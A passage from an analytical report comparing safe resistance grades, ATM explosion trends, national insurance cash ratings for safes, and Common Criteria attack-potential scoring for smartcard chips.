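None of these accounts credits a higher resistance grade or an EX or GAS mark. Dye makes the stolen money worthless without delaying the burglar, and EN 1143-1 has no way to score that loss of value.

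Police were also arresting the gangs. Berlin had 44 explosions in 2024 and six in 2025, and the city's government told its parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, that convictions had caused the fall. The BKA pointed to cooperation between banks and police and to arrests made with other countries, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Zahl gesprengter Geldautomaten sinkt deutlich* (2026). The Bavarian savings banks' association, Sparkassenverband Bayern, argues in *Keine verschärften Anforderungen für Banken wegen Angriffen auf Geldautomaten* (2025) that attacks fall permanently only when the police catch offenders, and that the banks' own measures merely support this.

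Several of these parties have a stake in the explanation they give. R+V advises its banks on the measures it praises. The savings banks were lobbying against stricter requirements, which they would have had to pay for.

In 2024 attacks fell by more than 70% in North Rhine-Westphalia but rose from 24 to 44 in Berlin, according to Fiedler (2025), in *Gesetz zu Geldautomatensprengungen im Bundestag*. This is some evidence, though weak, against a single nationwide cause such as the arrest of one large network, which would not easily explain both changes. But banks and police forces work differently from state to state, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to dye and how much to arrests.

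Vienna.at (2025) reports 13 explosions in Austria in both 2023 and 2024. There were 29 in 2025, and the thieves got no cash in 14 of them. Reuters attributes the rise to gangs driving further from home. If so, some gangs were still free and had come to prefer Austrian machines to German ones. But the fall in German attacks was many times larger than the rise in Austrian ones, so most of the attacks did not move to Austria.

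The published totals support the view that the banks' measures and the arrests worked together, but give little idea of how much either achieved alone. The strongest evidence that dye works would come from comparing similar machines with and without it in the same area and period, and the totals do not provide that comparison.

### The delay between a new method and its test

The cash-machine attacks suggest that a grade describes resistance only to the methods used in the test. The standard largely confirms this for explosions. A safe can reach grade VIII without anyone setting off a charge near it, and a safe that passes the EX test may keep less than a tenth of its resistance to someone making a hand-sized hole. The T2 trials, in which only the tools had changed, suggest that the same is true of cutting and drilling.

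A grade still gives some information about untested methods of attack, since a heavier barrier presumably helps against many of them. But the German totals do not separate machines by grade or mark, so they cannot show how much a higher grade helped in real explosions.

CEN's answer to new methods is to revise the standard and add marks. How well that works depends on the delay, which has varied widely:

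- **Core drills:** the first edition, in 1997, already had a test, as a foreword published by the Slovak standards office ÚNMS SR shows.
- **Solid explosives:** the EX test existed before the 2012 edition, and so at least seven years before German gangs turned to solid explosives in large numbers.
- **Gas:** CEN added the test in 2012, a year after Germany's twelve explosions and well before the worst years.
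- **Newer cutting tools:** the main tool list dates from 1997 and T2 from 2019, a delay of up to 22 years, depending on when each tool became common.
- **Hydraulic tools:** CEN opened its review in July 2024, and the test is still only a draft.

The committee wrote the explosives test early or nearly on time, but the gangs still broke into hundreds of machines a year. The marks are optional, and a new test doesn't protect machines that were already installed. Banks would have had to replace or reinforce those machines, which presumably took much longer than writing the test.

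The banks' other defences also became outdated. According to Cash.Online's *Zahl gesprengter Geldautomaten sinkt um fast 70 Prozent*, older dye systems worked reliably only against mechanical attacks, and banks needed newer ones that an explosion would set off. Insurers can speed up such upgrades by requiring changes at existing sites when they renew a policy, without waiting for CEN to publish a new edition.

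## British cash ratings

An insurer will normally cover £35,000 in cash left overnight in a British safe with a grade III plate inside its door, or £350,000 in jewellery and other valuables. The limit for valuables is always ten times the cash rating. Which? Trusted Traders' *Should you choose a digital or key-operated safe?*, a guide from a consumer organisation, lists the full scale.

| Grade | Cash overnight | Valuables |
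|---|---|---|
| 0 | £6,000 | £60,000 |
| I | £10,000 | £100,000 |
| II | £17,500 | £175,000 |
| III | £35,000 | £350,000 |
| IV | £60,000 | £600,000 |
| V | £100,000 | £1,000,000 |
| VI | £150,000 | £1,500,000 |

Neither the Association of Insurance Surveyors (AiS) nor any insurer appears to publish this scale. The AiS approval certificate for the Burton home safe gives a grade but no sum. NFU Mutual's *Risk Management Programme for Cash Handling*, a British insurer's guidance for its customers, says that the amount of cash determines the grade they need, then refers them to their insurance company for the limits.

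Retailers confirm parts of the scale. Lock and Key's *Installation and emergency support* lists the same sums for grades I to III, and Safe Options' *Insurance Approved Safes*, an online catalogue, lists the same sums for grade IV. For grades V and VI, the best support is the insurance annex that Malaysia added to the standard in 2014. Its seven sums are in euros, but all match the British ones at a single exchange rate.

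The cash ratings are less fixed for the higher grades. Lock and Key gives no sums from grade IV upwards and leaves them to the insurer. CIA Alarms' *How to choose the right safe first time* ends the ordinary range at £100,000 and says that anything above that needs a specialist vault.

### What the limit does for an insurer

The cash rating limits the insurer's loss from one theft. An insurer that covers a thousand shops with grade I safes doesn't know how much cash each safe holds, but it knows that no single burglary should cost it more than £10,000 for cash stolen from the safe. A shopkeeper can still put £50,000 in a grade I safe, but would bear £40,000 of the loss if it were stolen.

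Keeping to the limit also makes a safe a less attractive target. NFU Mutual warns that larger amounts of cash generally attract better organised and better equipped criminals. The sum in a safe therefore affects who attacks it as well as how often. A grade I safe holding £60,000 might attract a gang equipped to break into a grade IV safe.

The limit also gives the owner a reason to buy a better safe, and the extra cost can be small. Safe Options sells a compact grade IV safe for £3,006 and a slightly larger grade V model from the same maker for £3,372. The extra £366, paid once, raises the cash rating by £40,000. The price gap may be wider between safes with the same locks, because the grade IV safe has digital locks and the grade V safe has key locks, which usually cost less. The first steps up the scale cost more for each pound of cover. Safe Options sells a small grade 0 safe for £789,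 so moving from that to the grade IV safe adds about £2,200 to the price and £54,000 to the rating.

An owner whose cash exceeds a safe's limit can bank the surplus instead of buying a better safe. NFU Mutual recommends more frequent banking or cash collection, because this reduces both the amount on the premises and how long it is exposed. It also advises staff to move cash from tills to a safe, preferably before a till holds more than £250. That limit is about a twenty-fourth of the limit for a grade 0 safe, because a till offers almost no resistance.

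### The burglar's calculation

A burglar who thinks in terms of profit will attack a safe if:

p × s × V > C + R

The terms are:

- **p:** the chance of opening the safe and getting away with the contents
- **V:** the full value of the contents
- **s:** the share of that value that the burglar can turn into money
- **C:** the cost of tools, preparation and labour
- **R:** the price the burglar puts on the risk of arrest

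The insurer's limit holds down V. A higher grade lowers p and raises C, and it also raises R if the burglar has to make more noise or stay longer. Because the limit is tied to the grade, V can grow only when the other terms get worse for the burglar.

We can also use the inequality to test the tenfold rule. Suppose a burglar has a 30% chance of emptying a grade III safe and values the cost and risk together at £12,000. For cash, s is close to 1, so if the safe holds £35,000 in cash, the expected gain is £10,500 and the attack does not pay. If it holds £350,000 in jewellery that the burglar can sell for a tenth of its value, the expected gain is the same. If the burglar can sell the jewellery for a fifth of its value, the expected gain rises to £21,000 and the attack pays.

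The tenfold rule is therefore safe only if thieves get 10% or less of what the valuables are worth. None of the guides and catalogues that repeat the rule gives a figure for resale prices. The share must also vary widely, because a thief can melt gold and sell it near the market price, whereas a well-known necklace may be almost impossible to sell whole. A factor of ten is too generous for gold coins and possibly too strict for the necklace. Which? Trusted Traders hints at this problem when it advises owners of a specific high-value item to contact the insurer, who may want a higher rating than the item's value suggests.

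Other countries use smaller factors. The Irish ratings in Garda Síochána's *Secure Safes & Standards*, a police information sheet from 2018, allow valuables worth five times the cash limit, which fits a resale price of 20% of their value. *Burglary resistant safes*, from the Dutch supplier Nauta, allows about twice the cash limit for valuables in light security cabinets.

Even if 10% is right, the rule equalises only the burglar's gain. The insurer must pay the owner the full value of the jewellery, whatever the thief gets for it. At the same chance of a successful burglary, a grade III safe full of jewellery therefore costs the insurer ten times as much as one full of cash, and the premium has to cover that. The scale also does not cover safes that hold both. A safe filled to both limits would give the burglar up to twice the intended gain.

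### Pounds per resistance unit

Dividing each grade's cash rating by its resistance value gives the amount of cash an insurer allows per RU of tested resistance. Banknotes fit through a hand-sized hole, so the partial-access values are arguably the better guide for cash.

| Grade | £ per RU, complete access | £ per RU, partial access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| I | 200 | 333 |
| II | 219 | 350 |
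| III | 292 | 438 |
| IV | 333 | 500 |
| V | 370 | 556 |
| VI | 375 | 556 |

On either measure, British insurers allow more money per RU as the grade rises. At the lowest grades' rate of £200 per RU for complete access, grade III would be rated at £24,000 and grade VI at £80,000.

A burglar who can finish the job gets more money per minute from a full high-grade safe than from a full low-grade one. With a tool of coefficient 15, and leaving out basic values, a grade I safe filled to its cash limit yields £3,000 per minute of tool work, while a grade VI safe yields about £5,600. This seems backwards for a limit meant to discourage attacks.

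The answer depends on how likely someone is to interrupt the burglar. CEN intended the tool coefficients to reflect the risk of detection, so suppose that every RU carries the same small chance of interruption. The burglar then has to get through 50 RU without interruption at grade I and 400 RU at grade VI, and the chance of finishing falls faster than the score rises. The expected haul is the cash rating multiplied by that chance. These figures are illustrative:

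| Chance of interruption per RU | Grade I | Grade III | Grade VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £6,100 | £10,500 | £2,700 |
| 0.1% | £9,500 | £31,000 | £100,500 |

Although a full grade VI safe holds fifteen times as much as the grade I safe, it is the worst target of the three at 1% per RU, but by far the best at 0.1%. The rising scale therefore makes sense for a safe with a good alarm and a quick response, but not for one in an isolated building where nobody will hear a break-in.

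The Irish ratings apply this logic explicitly. With a monitored alarm, the recommended cash sum rises with the grade up to grade VI. Without one, it stays at €12,500 from grade II upwards. The British scale has a single column, and Certified Safes Ireland's *Frequently asked questions* criticises the AiS list for recommending the same cover with or without an alarm. The dealer has an interest in promoting the Irish ratings, but the calculation above supports its objection, especially for the higher grades. British insurers can still make up for the missing column by requiring an alarm in the policy.

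A second explanation for the rising figures is that few burglars have the skill and equipment to break into a grade V or VI safe. An insurer might cover more cash if only a handful of gangs could steal it. NFU Mutual's warning weakens this argument, since larger sums attract the gangs most likely to have that skill and equipment.

### What the cover depends on

The European Security Systems Association (2017) promises buyers of safes with its mark "guaranteed insurance coverage" and clearly better premiums. Insurers and police describe something more conditional. Besides a valid certificate, cover can depend on the following:

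- **Anchoring:** NFU Mutual wants any safe under one tonne fixed to its base as the manufacturer specifies.
- **Keys and codes:** staff must take every safe key away when the premises are empty outside business hours, and must not leave the combination there. NFU Mutual links this to the conditions of its policies.
- **Alarm:** if the premises have an intruder alarm, NFU Mutual advises extending it to the safe itself, for instance with a device that fits over the lock.
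- **Delay for staff:** where a business sometimes holds a lot of cash, the same guidance calls for a time-delay lock and a notice that says so. This deals with robbery during opening hours.
- **The insurer's agreement:** the Irish police sheet makes every sum subject to a risk assessment and to the insurer's approval in each case.

The conditions on keys and alarms fill gaps in the laboratory test, which covers neither.

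Owners are most likely to miss the last condition. A safe seller can advertise a cash rating, but only the insurer can agree to it. Lee Wright of Slingsby, a supplier of workplace equipment, told The Retail Bulletin that insurers often require a higher standard of safe for the contents, and that retailers can easily end up with uninsured safes without realising. Allsafes, an Irish dealer, also describes cash ratings as guidelines and warns that an insurer may apply its own.

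### How old the figures are

The Malaysian annex makes it possible to estimate the age of the British scale. The Department of Standards Malaysia took its figures from the ECB·S website. With the missing thousands restored, the figures for grades 0 to VI are €9,000, €15,000, €26,000, €51,000, €88,000, €146,000 and €219,000. A second column gives the equivalent in ringgit, at exactly four to the euro.

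Multiplying the seven British sums by 1.46 and rounding to the nearest thousand gives all seven euro figures. A rate below about 1.458 or above about 1.463 gives the wrong result for at least one grade. Whoever prepared the euro figures therefore almost certainly converted the present British scale at about €1.46 to the pound.

The annex converts the British limit of £35,000 for grade III to €51,000, or about €1.46 to the pound. The pound has not been worth that much since 2007, so the British scale seems to date from 2007 or earlier, although someone may have used an outdated rate. The conversion was out of date by 2014, when Malaysia published the annex. The pound averaged about €1.24 that year, which made £35,000 worth about €43,000.

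Old conversions may also explain some of the inflated ratings that Certified Safes Ireland accuses other suppliers of inventing. The euro sums on the Allsafes website nearly match those in the annex, and for the lower grades they exceed the official Irish sums.

The limits in pounds have apparently not changed. Mike Palmer Consultancy's slides from about 2011 include the claim that grade I safes "are insured for £10,000", and retailers still use that figure. British consumer prices have risen by roughly 70% since 2007. If the limits had kept pace, the grade III limit would now be about £59,500, almost exactly the present limit for grade IV. Most of the scale shows a similar gap. The grade I limit would have risen from £10,000 to £17,000, close to the present limit for grade II, and the grade IV limit from £60,000 to £102,000, close to the present limit for grade V. A shop whose takings have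 risen with prices therefore needs a safe about one grade higher than in 2007 to insure them.

This erosion may suit insurers, because cutting tools have improved over the same period and a limit that shrinks in real terms partly offsets that improvement. But no published account suggests that insurers left the figures unchanged for this reason, and the two effects would match only by chance.

The annex also suggests grade V for an international bank or an expensive jeweller. For property with no price, such as documents, it leaves owners to decide the intrinsic value. A second annex assigns grades for Malaysian government documents by secrecy instead of monetary value. It gives grades 0 to 3 for restricted and confidential documents and most strongly recommends grades 8 to 10 for top secret ones.

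### Claims data or custom

Nobody appears to have published claims figures to support the British ratings. The closest thing to an explanation comes from a dealer, Allsafes, whose *Cash rating €90,000* attributes cash ratings to "security and insurance industry expertise", that is, to judgement.

The scale seems to be based more on custom than on calculation. The sums are round, the rating for valuables is ten times the cash rating at every grade, and the figures have apparently stayed the same for almost two decades while prices and tools changed. Ratings based on claims would probably have changed at least once in that time. According to Certified Safes Ireland, AiS also recommends cash ratings for safes that it admits no one has tested or assessed. Many of these safes are presumably older than the European standard, so a surveyor has to rely mostly on experience.

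Limits set by custom can still be informative. An insurer that kept losing £35,000 from grade III safes would notice and could tighten its terms at the next renewal. The scale's long use is therefore weak evidence that the limits are not much too high. It provides no evidence about whether they are too low, because an unnecessarily strict limit produces no claims to reveal the mistake.

To set the limits from data, insurers would need to know how many safes of each grade they cover, how often burglars attack them and how often those attacks succeed. They would also have to separate safes with alarms from safes without. For grade I this may be feasible if insurers pool their records. Burglars probably attack so few grade VI safes in a year that an insurer would have to rely on judgement even with perfect records.

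## German, Austrian and Dutch insured sums

A British insurer will normally cover £35,000 in cash overnight in a grade III safe. In Germany and Austria the recommended limit for the same safe is €100,000 in a shop and €200,000 in a private home, and a certified alarm doubles both. The Dutch figure for cash is €45,000. The certificate is the same in all four countries, so the test does not explain the differences.

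### The German recommendations

The German test house VdS publishes limits for each grade in its *Technische Kommentare* (2024). It says they come from long experience and from work with police and insurers. The limits are not binding, and each insurer agrees the actual limit with its customer.

| Grade | Home, no alarm | Home, with alarm | Business, no alarm | Business, with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
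| 0 | €40,000 | €80,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 |
| I | €65,000 | €130,000 | €20,000 | €40,000 |
| II | €100,000 | €200,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| III | €200,000 | €400,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| IV | €400,000 | €800,000 | €150,000 | €300,000 |
| V | by agreement | by agreement | €250,000 | €500,000 |
| VI | not listed | not listed | €375,000 | €750,000 |
| VII | not listed | not listed | €500,000 | €1,000,000 |

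VdS's list for homes ends at grade IV. The entry "by agreement" comes from the safe maker Wertheim, whose *Security Classes & Insurance Rates* otherwise repeats the German sums for grades I to V. VdS advises asking the insurer's head office about business safes of grade VIII and above.

A core-drill mark (CD) raises the business limit. A grade IV safe with the mark has the same limit as a plain grade V safe. With an alarm, that limit is €500,000, compared with €300,000 for a plain grade IV safe. The explosives mark (EX) does not raise the limit, which fits the tests, since CD is far harder to earn. The limit for cash-machine safes is also the same with or without EX and GAS, which is more surprising because explosions became the main threat. The insured sums therefore give banks no reason to buy these marks, though insurers may prefer to demand them as a condition of cover.

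For safes older than the European standard, VdS estimated how long each type would take to open with suitable tools, converted the times into RU and placed each type between two modern grades. An insurer can then use the limit of the lower grade, so an old armoured safe of class D 10, which falls between grades III and IV, can have the grade III limit. VdS warns that some of these estimates rest on a few unrepresentative tests and that the quality of the old safes varied widely.

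### Why businesses get less

At every grade on both lists, the limit for a business is at most half the limit for a household. VdS gives no reason for this alongside its tables. The most likely reason is that businesses are better targets, because they regularly hold cash and are often empty at night.

VdS's other guidance supports that explanation. Its *Sicherungsrichtlinien für Geschäfte und Betriebe* (2014), a guide to securing business premises, ranks trades by hazard, with schools and car workshops in the lower classes and opticians, tobacconists and jewellers in the higher ones. VdS also considers safes up to grade II unsuitable for storing a bank's valuables outside business hours, even though it recommends a limit of €100,000 for a grade II safe in a shop with an alarm.

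The sums follow this reasoning only loosely. A jeweller and a school have the same limit for the same safe, unless the insurer decides otherwise. Without an alarm, a household gets four times the business limit at grade 0, 3.25 times at grade I, twice at grades II and III, and about 2.7 times at grade IV. The ratio would be unlikely to fall and then rise again if it measured how much more often burglars attack businesses than households.

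Another possible explanation is that household policies also limit the share of cover that can go to valuables. VdS tells insurers and householders to agree on this share. Valuables include cash, jewellery, securities, furs, art and most things over a hundred years old. A household with a €200,000 limit may therefore have much less cover for the contents of its safe.

The gap between home and business limits is widest for light security cabinets. An EN 14450 class S2 cabinet has a limit of €30,000 in a home. In a business, VdS treats anything below grade 0, including S2 cabinets, as an ordinary locked cupboard with a limit of €2,500, one-twelfth of the home limit.

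### What doubling the limit assumes

VdS doubles the household limit when an approved intruder alarm monitors the safe itself. Detectors must cover all sides against someone reaching through or carrying the safe away, and must show whether the door is open or unlocked. An alarm on the shop door alone doesn't qualify. For businesses, the full VdS sums require an alarm, and the insurer halves them if there is none.

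The alarm is meant to bring someone to the premises while the burglar is still working. VdS's household guide, *Sicherungsrichtlinien für Haushalte* (2022), calls for planners to match the alarm, the physical barriers and the expected response time so that help can arrive before the burglar gets through. In a conventional layout, according to VdS, the alarm sounds only after all the barriers have failed, so the barriers give responders no extra time to arrive.

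An approved alarm signals a monitoring centre, which can send a guard. Police normally hear of a break-in only after the security company has checked the alarm. A silent remote alarm does not alert the burglar, whereas a siren may frighten him off. VdS recommends using both.

Doubling the limit doubles the most an insurer can lose in one theft. If every safe is full, the insurer's average loss stays the same only if the alarm prevents half of the thefts that would otherwise have succeeded. Whether it does so depends on the grade as well as the response. With a tool coefficient of 10, and leaving out basic values, complete access takes:

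- 5 minutes at grade I (50 RU)
- 12 minutes at grade III (120 RU)
- 18 minutes at grade IV (180 RU)

Suppose the alarm goes off when the tool first touches the safe and a guard arrives 15 minutes later. The guard interrupts the burglar at the grade IV safe but is too late for the other two. The exact minutes mean little, because these are laboratory times and detectors on doors and windows can raise the alarm earlier. But the difference between the grades remains, and a uniform factor of two does not account for it, or for whether the shop is beside the guard's depot or half an hour away.

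VdS recognises that an alarm needs something to delay the burglar, so an alarm has no effect on the limit for cabinets of classes S1 and S2 or for ordinary locked cupboards. The minimum conditions of the German insurer Interlloyd (*Mindestsicherungen*) state a similar principle for premises in general, that an alarm cannot normally make up for missing physical protection.

The factor of two also doesn't hold at the top of the scale. In a German bank, the limit for a grade XIII strongroom is €10 million with an alarm but is capped at €1 million without one, a tenfold difference. Like the Irish cap, this one makes sense because, if nobody is coming, a thicker wall only delays the burglar.

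### Safes, strongrooms, cash machines and deposit systems

The Austrian security industry's association, VSÖ, recommends maximum sums in a single table from 2014. VSÖ assigns each product to a security class, from EN S1 to EN 14, and gives each class a limit. Safes, strongrooms, cash-machine safes and deposit systems all use this scale, so in most classes they have the same limit. A grade III safe, cash-machine safe or deposit system belongs to class EN 3 and has a business limit of €100,000, or €200,000 with an alarm.

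VSÖ distinguishes safes from strongrooms only in classes EN 8 to EN 10. In EN 8, a strongroom with an alarm has a limit of €1.5 million, while the owner of a safe with an alarm has to ask the insurer for the limit. Without an alarm, the limits are €750,000 for a strongroom and €500,000 for a safe.

A solid concrete strongroom can also get its class from the approved design rules it was built to, rather than from an attack test. VSÖ places the strongest of these designs in EN 11, with a limit of €5 million. A deposit system built to the Austrian industry's own rules takes the class of the safe that receives the deposits, but no higher than EN 6 unless the chute leads into a strongroom.

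The German limits for banks distinguish the four types more clearly. These are VdS's sums with an alarm:

| Grade | Safe | Strongroom | Cash-machine safe | Deposit system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | €200,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| V | €500,000 | €500,000 | €400,000 | €500,000 |
| VII | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €750,000 | €1,000,000 |
| VIII | ask insurer | €1,500,000 | ask insurer | ask insurer |
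| X | ask insurer | €4,000,000 | no such grade | ask insurer |

The lower limits for cash-machine safes have some basis in the test, because CEN accepts a lower score when the team enlarges a banknote opening. At grade V, both the score and the limit are about a fifth lower. But the score is also about a fifth lower at grade III, where the limit does not change. VdS does not explain the difference, and the match at grade V may be a coincidence.

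### The Dutch guide

Dutch insurers have a simpler guide, *Information flyer safes*, from Vereniging Geld- en Waardeberging, an association for the storage of money and valuables. It lists one sum for cash and one for valuables at each grade, and does not distinguish between homes and businesses.

| Grade | Cash | Valuables |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €7,000 | €14,000 |
| I | €10,000 | €20,000 |
| II | €25,000 | €50,000 |
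| III | €45,000 | €90,000 |
| IV | €75,000 | €150,000 |
| V | €125,000 | €250,000 |
| VI | €250,000 | €500,000 |

The association states its assumptions, which the British scale does not. The sums are for a safe in an urban building with nobody living there, no guard and no other security. If the owner adds protection, the insurer may raise the limit, but the guide doesn't specify by how much. The insurer therefore has more freedom than under the German factor of two to consider how quickly help would arrive, but the owner has less idea how much an alarm would raise the limit.

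The limit for valuables is twice the cash limit in the Netherlands, five times in Ireland and ten times in Britain, while the German tables give one sum for both. If these factors reflected what thieves get for stolen jewellery, thieves would get 10% of its value in Britain, 20% in Ireland, 50% in the Netherlands and 100% in Germany. Prices for stolen goods can't plausibly differ that much between neighbouring countries, especially since thieves can drive them across a border. At most one of these factors can be about right for a given kind of valuable.

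### One grade III safe in four countries

The table compares the limits for a single grade III safe. The amounts in brackets assume €1.15 to the pound.

| Country and use | Cash, no alarm | Cash, with alarm | Valuables, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £35,000 (€40,000) | same scale | £350,000 (€400,000) |
| Netherlands | €45,000 | insurer may raise it | €90,000 |
| Germany, business | €100,000 | €200,000 | €100,000, including cash |
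| Germany, home | €200,000 | €400,000 | €200,000, including cash |
| Austria, business | €100,000 | €200,000 | €100,000, including cash |
| Austria, home | €200,000 | €400,000 | €200,000, including cash |

The highest cash limit is ten times the lowest, so insurers allow between about €335 and €3,300 per RU for complete access. Some of this range comes from differences in alarms and types of premises, which affect the risk, but the limits for a business without an alarm still range from €40,000 to €100,000.

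No country is consistently the most cautious. Britain has the lowest limit for cash but the highest for valuables when there is no alarm. If more burglaries or better equipped burglars explained the low cash limit, British insurers would presumably be stricter about valuables too.

The countries agree more closely on how much a higher grade should raise the insured sum. In the next table, each scale starts at 1 for grade I. The first row shows the minimum score for complete access.

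| | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance value | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Britain, cash | 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Netherlands, cash | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Germany, business | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| Germany, home | 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 | – | – |

All four scales put the grades in the same order, and by grade III all of them have risen faster than the test score. The test therefore seems to show which safe should have more cover and roughly how much more. Insurers still have to choose the amount for the first step themselves, and the limit for a grade I safe can be about €10,000 or €65,000, depending on the country and the premises.

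The scales are probably not independent, so even their similar steepness is weaker evidence than it looks. The Austrian sums match the German ones for businesses up to grade VII and for homes from grade I to grade IV. The Dutch limits for valuables equal the German limits for businesses without an alarm at grades I, II, IV and V. Round numbers can match by chance, but four matches out of six suggest that one country borrowed from the other or that both used an older list.

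The tables also leave out premiums. A German insurer can offer a higher limit if it charges enough for it, so a higher limit doesn't prove that the insurer trusts the safe more. Comparing the countries properly would require premiums and losses for each grade, and none of these guides includes them.

### How old the sums are

The May 1995 date in a note on an older German price list probably refers to the edition of VDMA 24992, a German engineering rule for steel cabinets, and does not show how old the limits for graded safes are. The note appears in Wertheim's *Sicherheitsklassen und Versicherungssummen* under the limits for cabinets built to that rule, not under those for safes graded to EN 1143-1. Tresorforum's *Aufbewahrungsvorschriften*, a retailer's sheet on storing guns, cites the same rule as "Stand 05/95".

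VSÖ had already published almost all of those limits in 2014, ten years before the current VdS edition. German consumer prices rose by about a quarter in that time, so the limits lost about a fifth of their real value. VdS gives no separate limit for safes with the T2 mark.

Recommended limits for the old steel cabinets have fallen. Wertheim's list recommended €40,000 for a class B cabinet of at least 200 kg in a home, and VdS now recommends €10,000. In a business, the limit for a class B cabinet of at least 300 kg has fallen from €10,000 to €2,500. The construction rule was withdrawn at the end of 2003, for security reasons according to Polizei Bremen's *Tresore* (2014), and the engineering association's quality checks ended with it. Insurers evidently reduce a limit once they stop trusting a whole class of product. Gradual changes, such as inflation or slightly better cutting discs, seem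 to have much less effect.

### Conditions that can defeat a claim

The insurer Provinzial tells customers not to rely on the sums that manufacturers and dealers advertise. According to Provinzial's *Wertschutzschränke* (2021), these sums are guidance, and the customer's local Provinzial office decides which sum to approve for a safe and which grade to require. Bremen's police also advise people to check the insurer's requirements before they buy.

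Provinzial also sets conditions that do not come from EN 1143-1. A safe must weigh at least 200 kg in a home and 300 kg in a business, and anchoring does not make up for missing weight. A certified grade II safe weighing 150 kg would therefore fail Provinzial's conditions. VdS requires only that safes under 1,000 kg be anchored properly.

Anchoring is the condition most likely to cause a dispute after a theft. According to the VdS household guide, burglars often carry off safes weighing several hundred kilograms and open them elsewhere. The guide warns that leaving a safe unanchored or putting it in an unsecured area can endanger the insurance cover. VdS provides a form on which the installer confirms the anchoring, so the owner can prove it years later. In Austria, VSÖ makes anchoring a condition of insurance for safes under a tonne and requires a declaration of conformity.

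VdS lists adapting a cash-machine safe for home use among the alterations that void a safe's approval. Provinzial adds that a safe damaged in a break-in loses its VdS approval, so an owner who keeps using it may have no valid grade if a later burglary succeeds.

A business that installs an outdoor key box for the fire brigade after taking out its policy must tell the insurer, because VdS warns that the box can count as an increase in risk under German insurance law. Failing to carry out security measures written into the contract can also endanger the cover. These warnings come from guides, not court decisions, so they identify likely grounds for a dispute but do not show how often insurers refuse to pay or whether courts agree.

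## Attack points for smartcards and payment terminals

The chip in a bank card holds secret keys, and a thief who extracts them may be able to copy the card. Laboratories grade these chips, as they do safes, by attacking samples and scoring the effort in points. The total, called the attack potential, is the closest digital equivalent of a safe's resistance value.

The attack-points method is part of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. Its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), has the same content as ISO/IEC 18045:2022, according to the IT security company atsec (2024). Evaluators give points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment, then add them up.

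Smartcard chips have their own points table. SOG-IS, a group of European certification authorities, keeps it in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adapted that text for the EU certification scheme in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The scheme's expert group endorsed the new version in March 2025, but the European Commission had not yet adopted it when ENISA published it.

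### The points table

Evaluators score each factor twice, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another chip.

| Factor | Level | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
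| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement) | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (known to only a few individuals) | 9 | not practical |
| Chips needed | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
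| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Several bespoke types | 7 | 8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

A proficient attacker can follow existing instructions, while an expert can devise new attacks or adapt old ones. The equipment rating depends mainly on purchase price. Anything up to €10,000 is standard and anything over €200,000 is bespoke.

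Special test samples are chips that let the evaluator switch off protections or work with a known key. They save a lot of time, but a thief would find them hard to get. The evaluator therefore scores the attack with and without them and normally uses the lower result.

Evaluators can also judge that an attack is not practical, for example because it would use up too many chips. The attack then gets the top rating regardless of its other points. For a production run of 20,000, the limit for repeating an attack is 248 chips.

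The total determines the rating, which is the highest attack potential that the chip can resist:

| Rating | Total points |
|---|---|
| None | up to 15 |
| Basic | 16 to 20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21 to 24 |
| Moderate | 25 to 30 |
| High | 31 or more |

GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips, still listed these thresholds in May 2026. The general manual uses different tables and values, so 25 points on one scale are not equivalent to 25 on the other.

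### One attack scored in full

Thiebeauld (2015) published a worked example in which an attacker extracts an encryption key by statistically analysing measurements from the chip. The points he assigns match the 2025 table.

| Factor | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
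| Chips needed | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The attack scores 26 points. If evaluators find nothing easier, the chip resists attackers with Moderate potential but not those with High potential.

Six of those points depend on the design staying secret. If the documents leaked, the score would fall to 20 and the rating would drop two levels to Basic, although the chip would be the same. A leak cannot lower a safe's score in this way, because the test team has the drawings from the start.

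### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general manual does not separate the two phases. ENISA says smartcard users need the distinction to manage their risks, because experts may take months to demonstrate an attack for the first time, while the next attacker may need only a script from the internet. The method assumes that a different person repeats the attack with full instructions. ENISA calls this the worst case, because rival criminal groups may not share what they know.

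A safe does not need separate scores for finding an attack and repeating it. Someone who has cut open one grade III safe still has to cut through the steel of the next one, even if they know its weak point. The team's exploratory attacks do not count, so finding the best attack adds almost nothing to the resistance value, which is in effect a score for repeating an attack.

The difference affects how much value a product can reasonably protect. Suppose finding an attack costs F, repeating it costs E per device, and each device is worth V to the thief. Attacking N devices pays if:

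N × V > F + N × E

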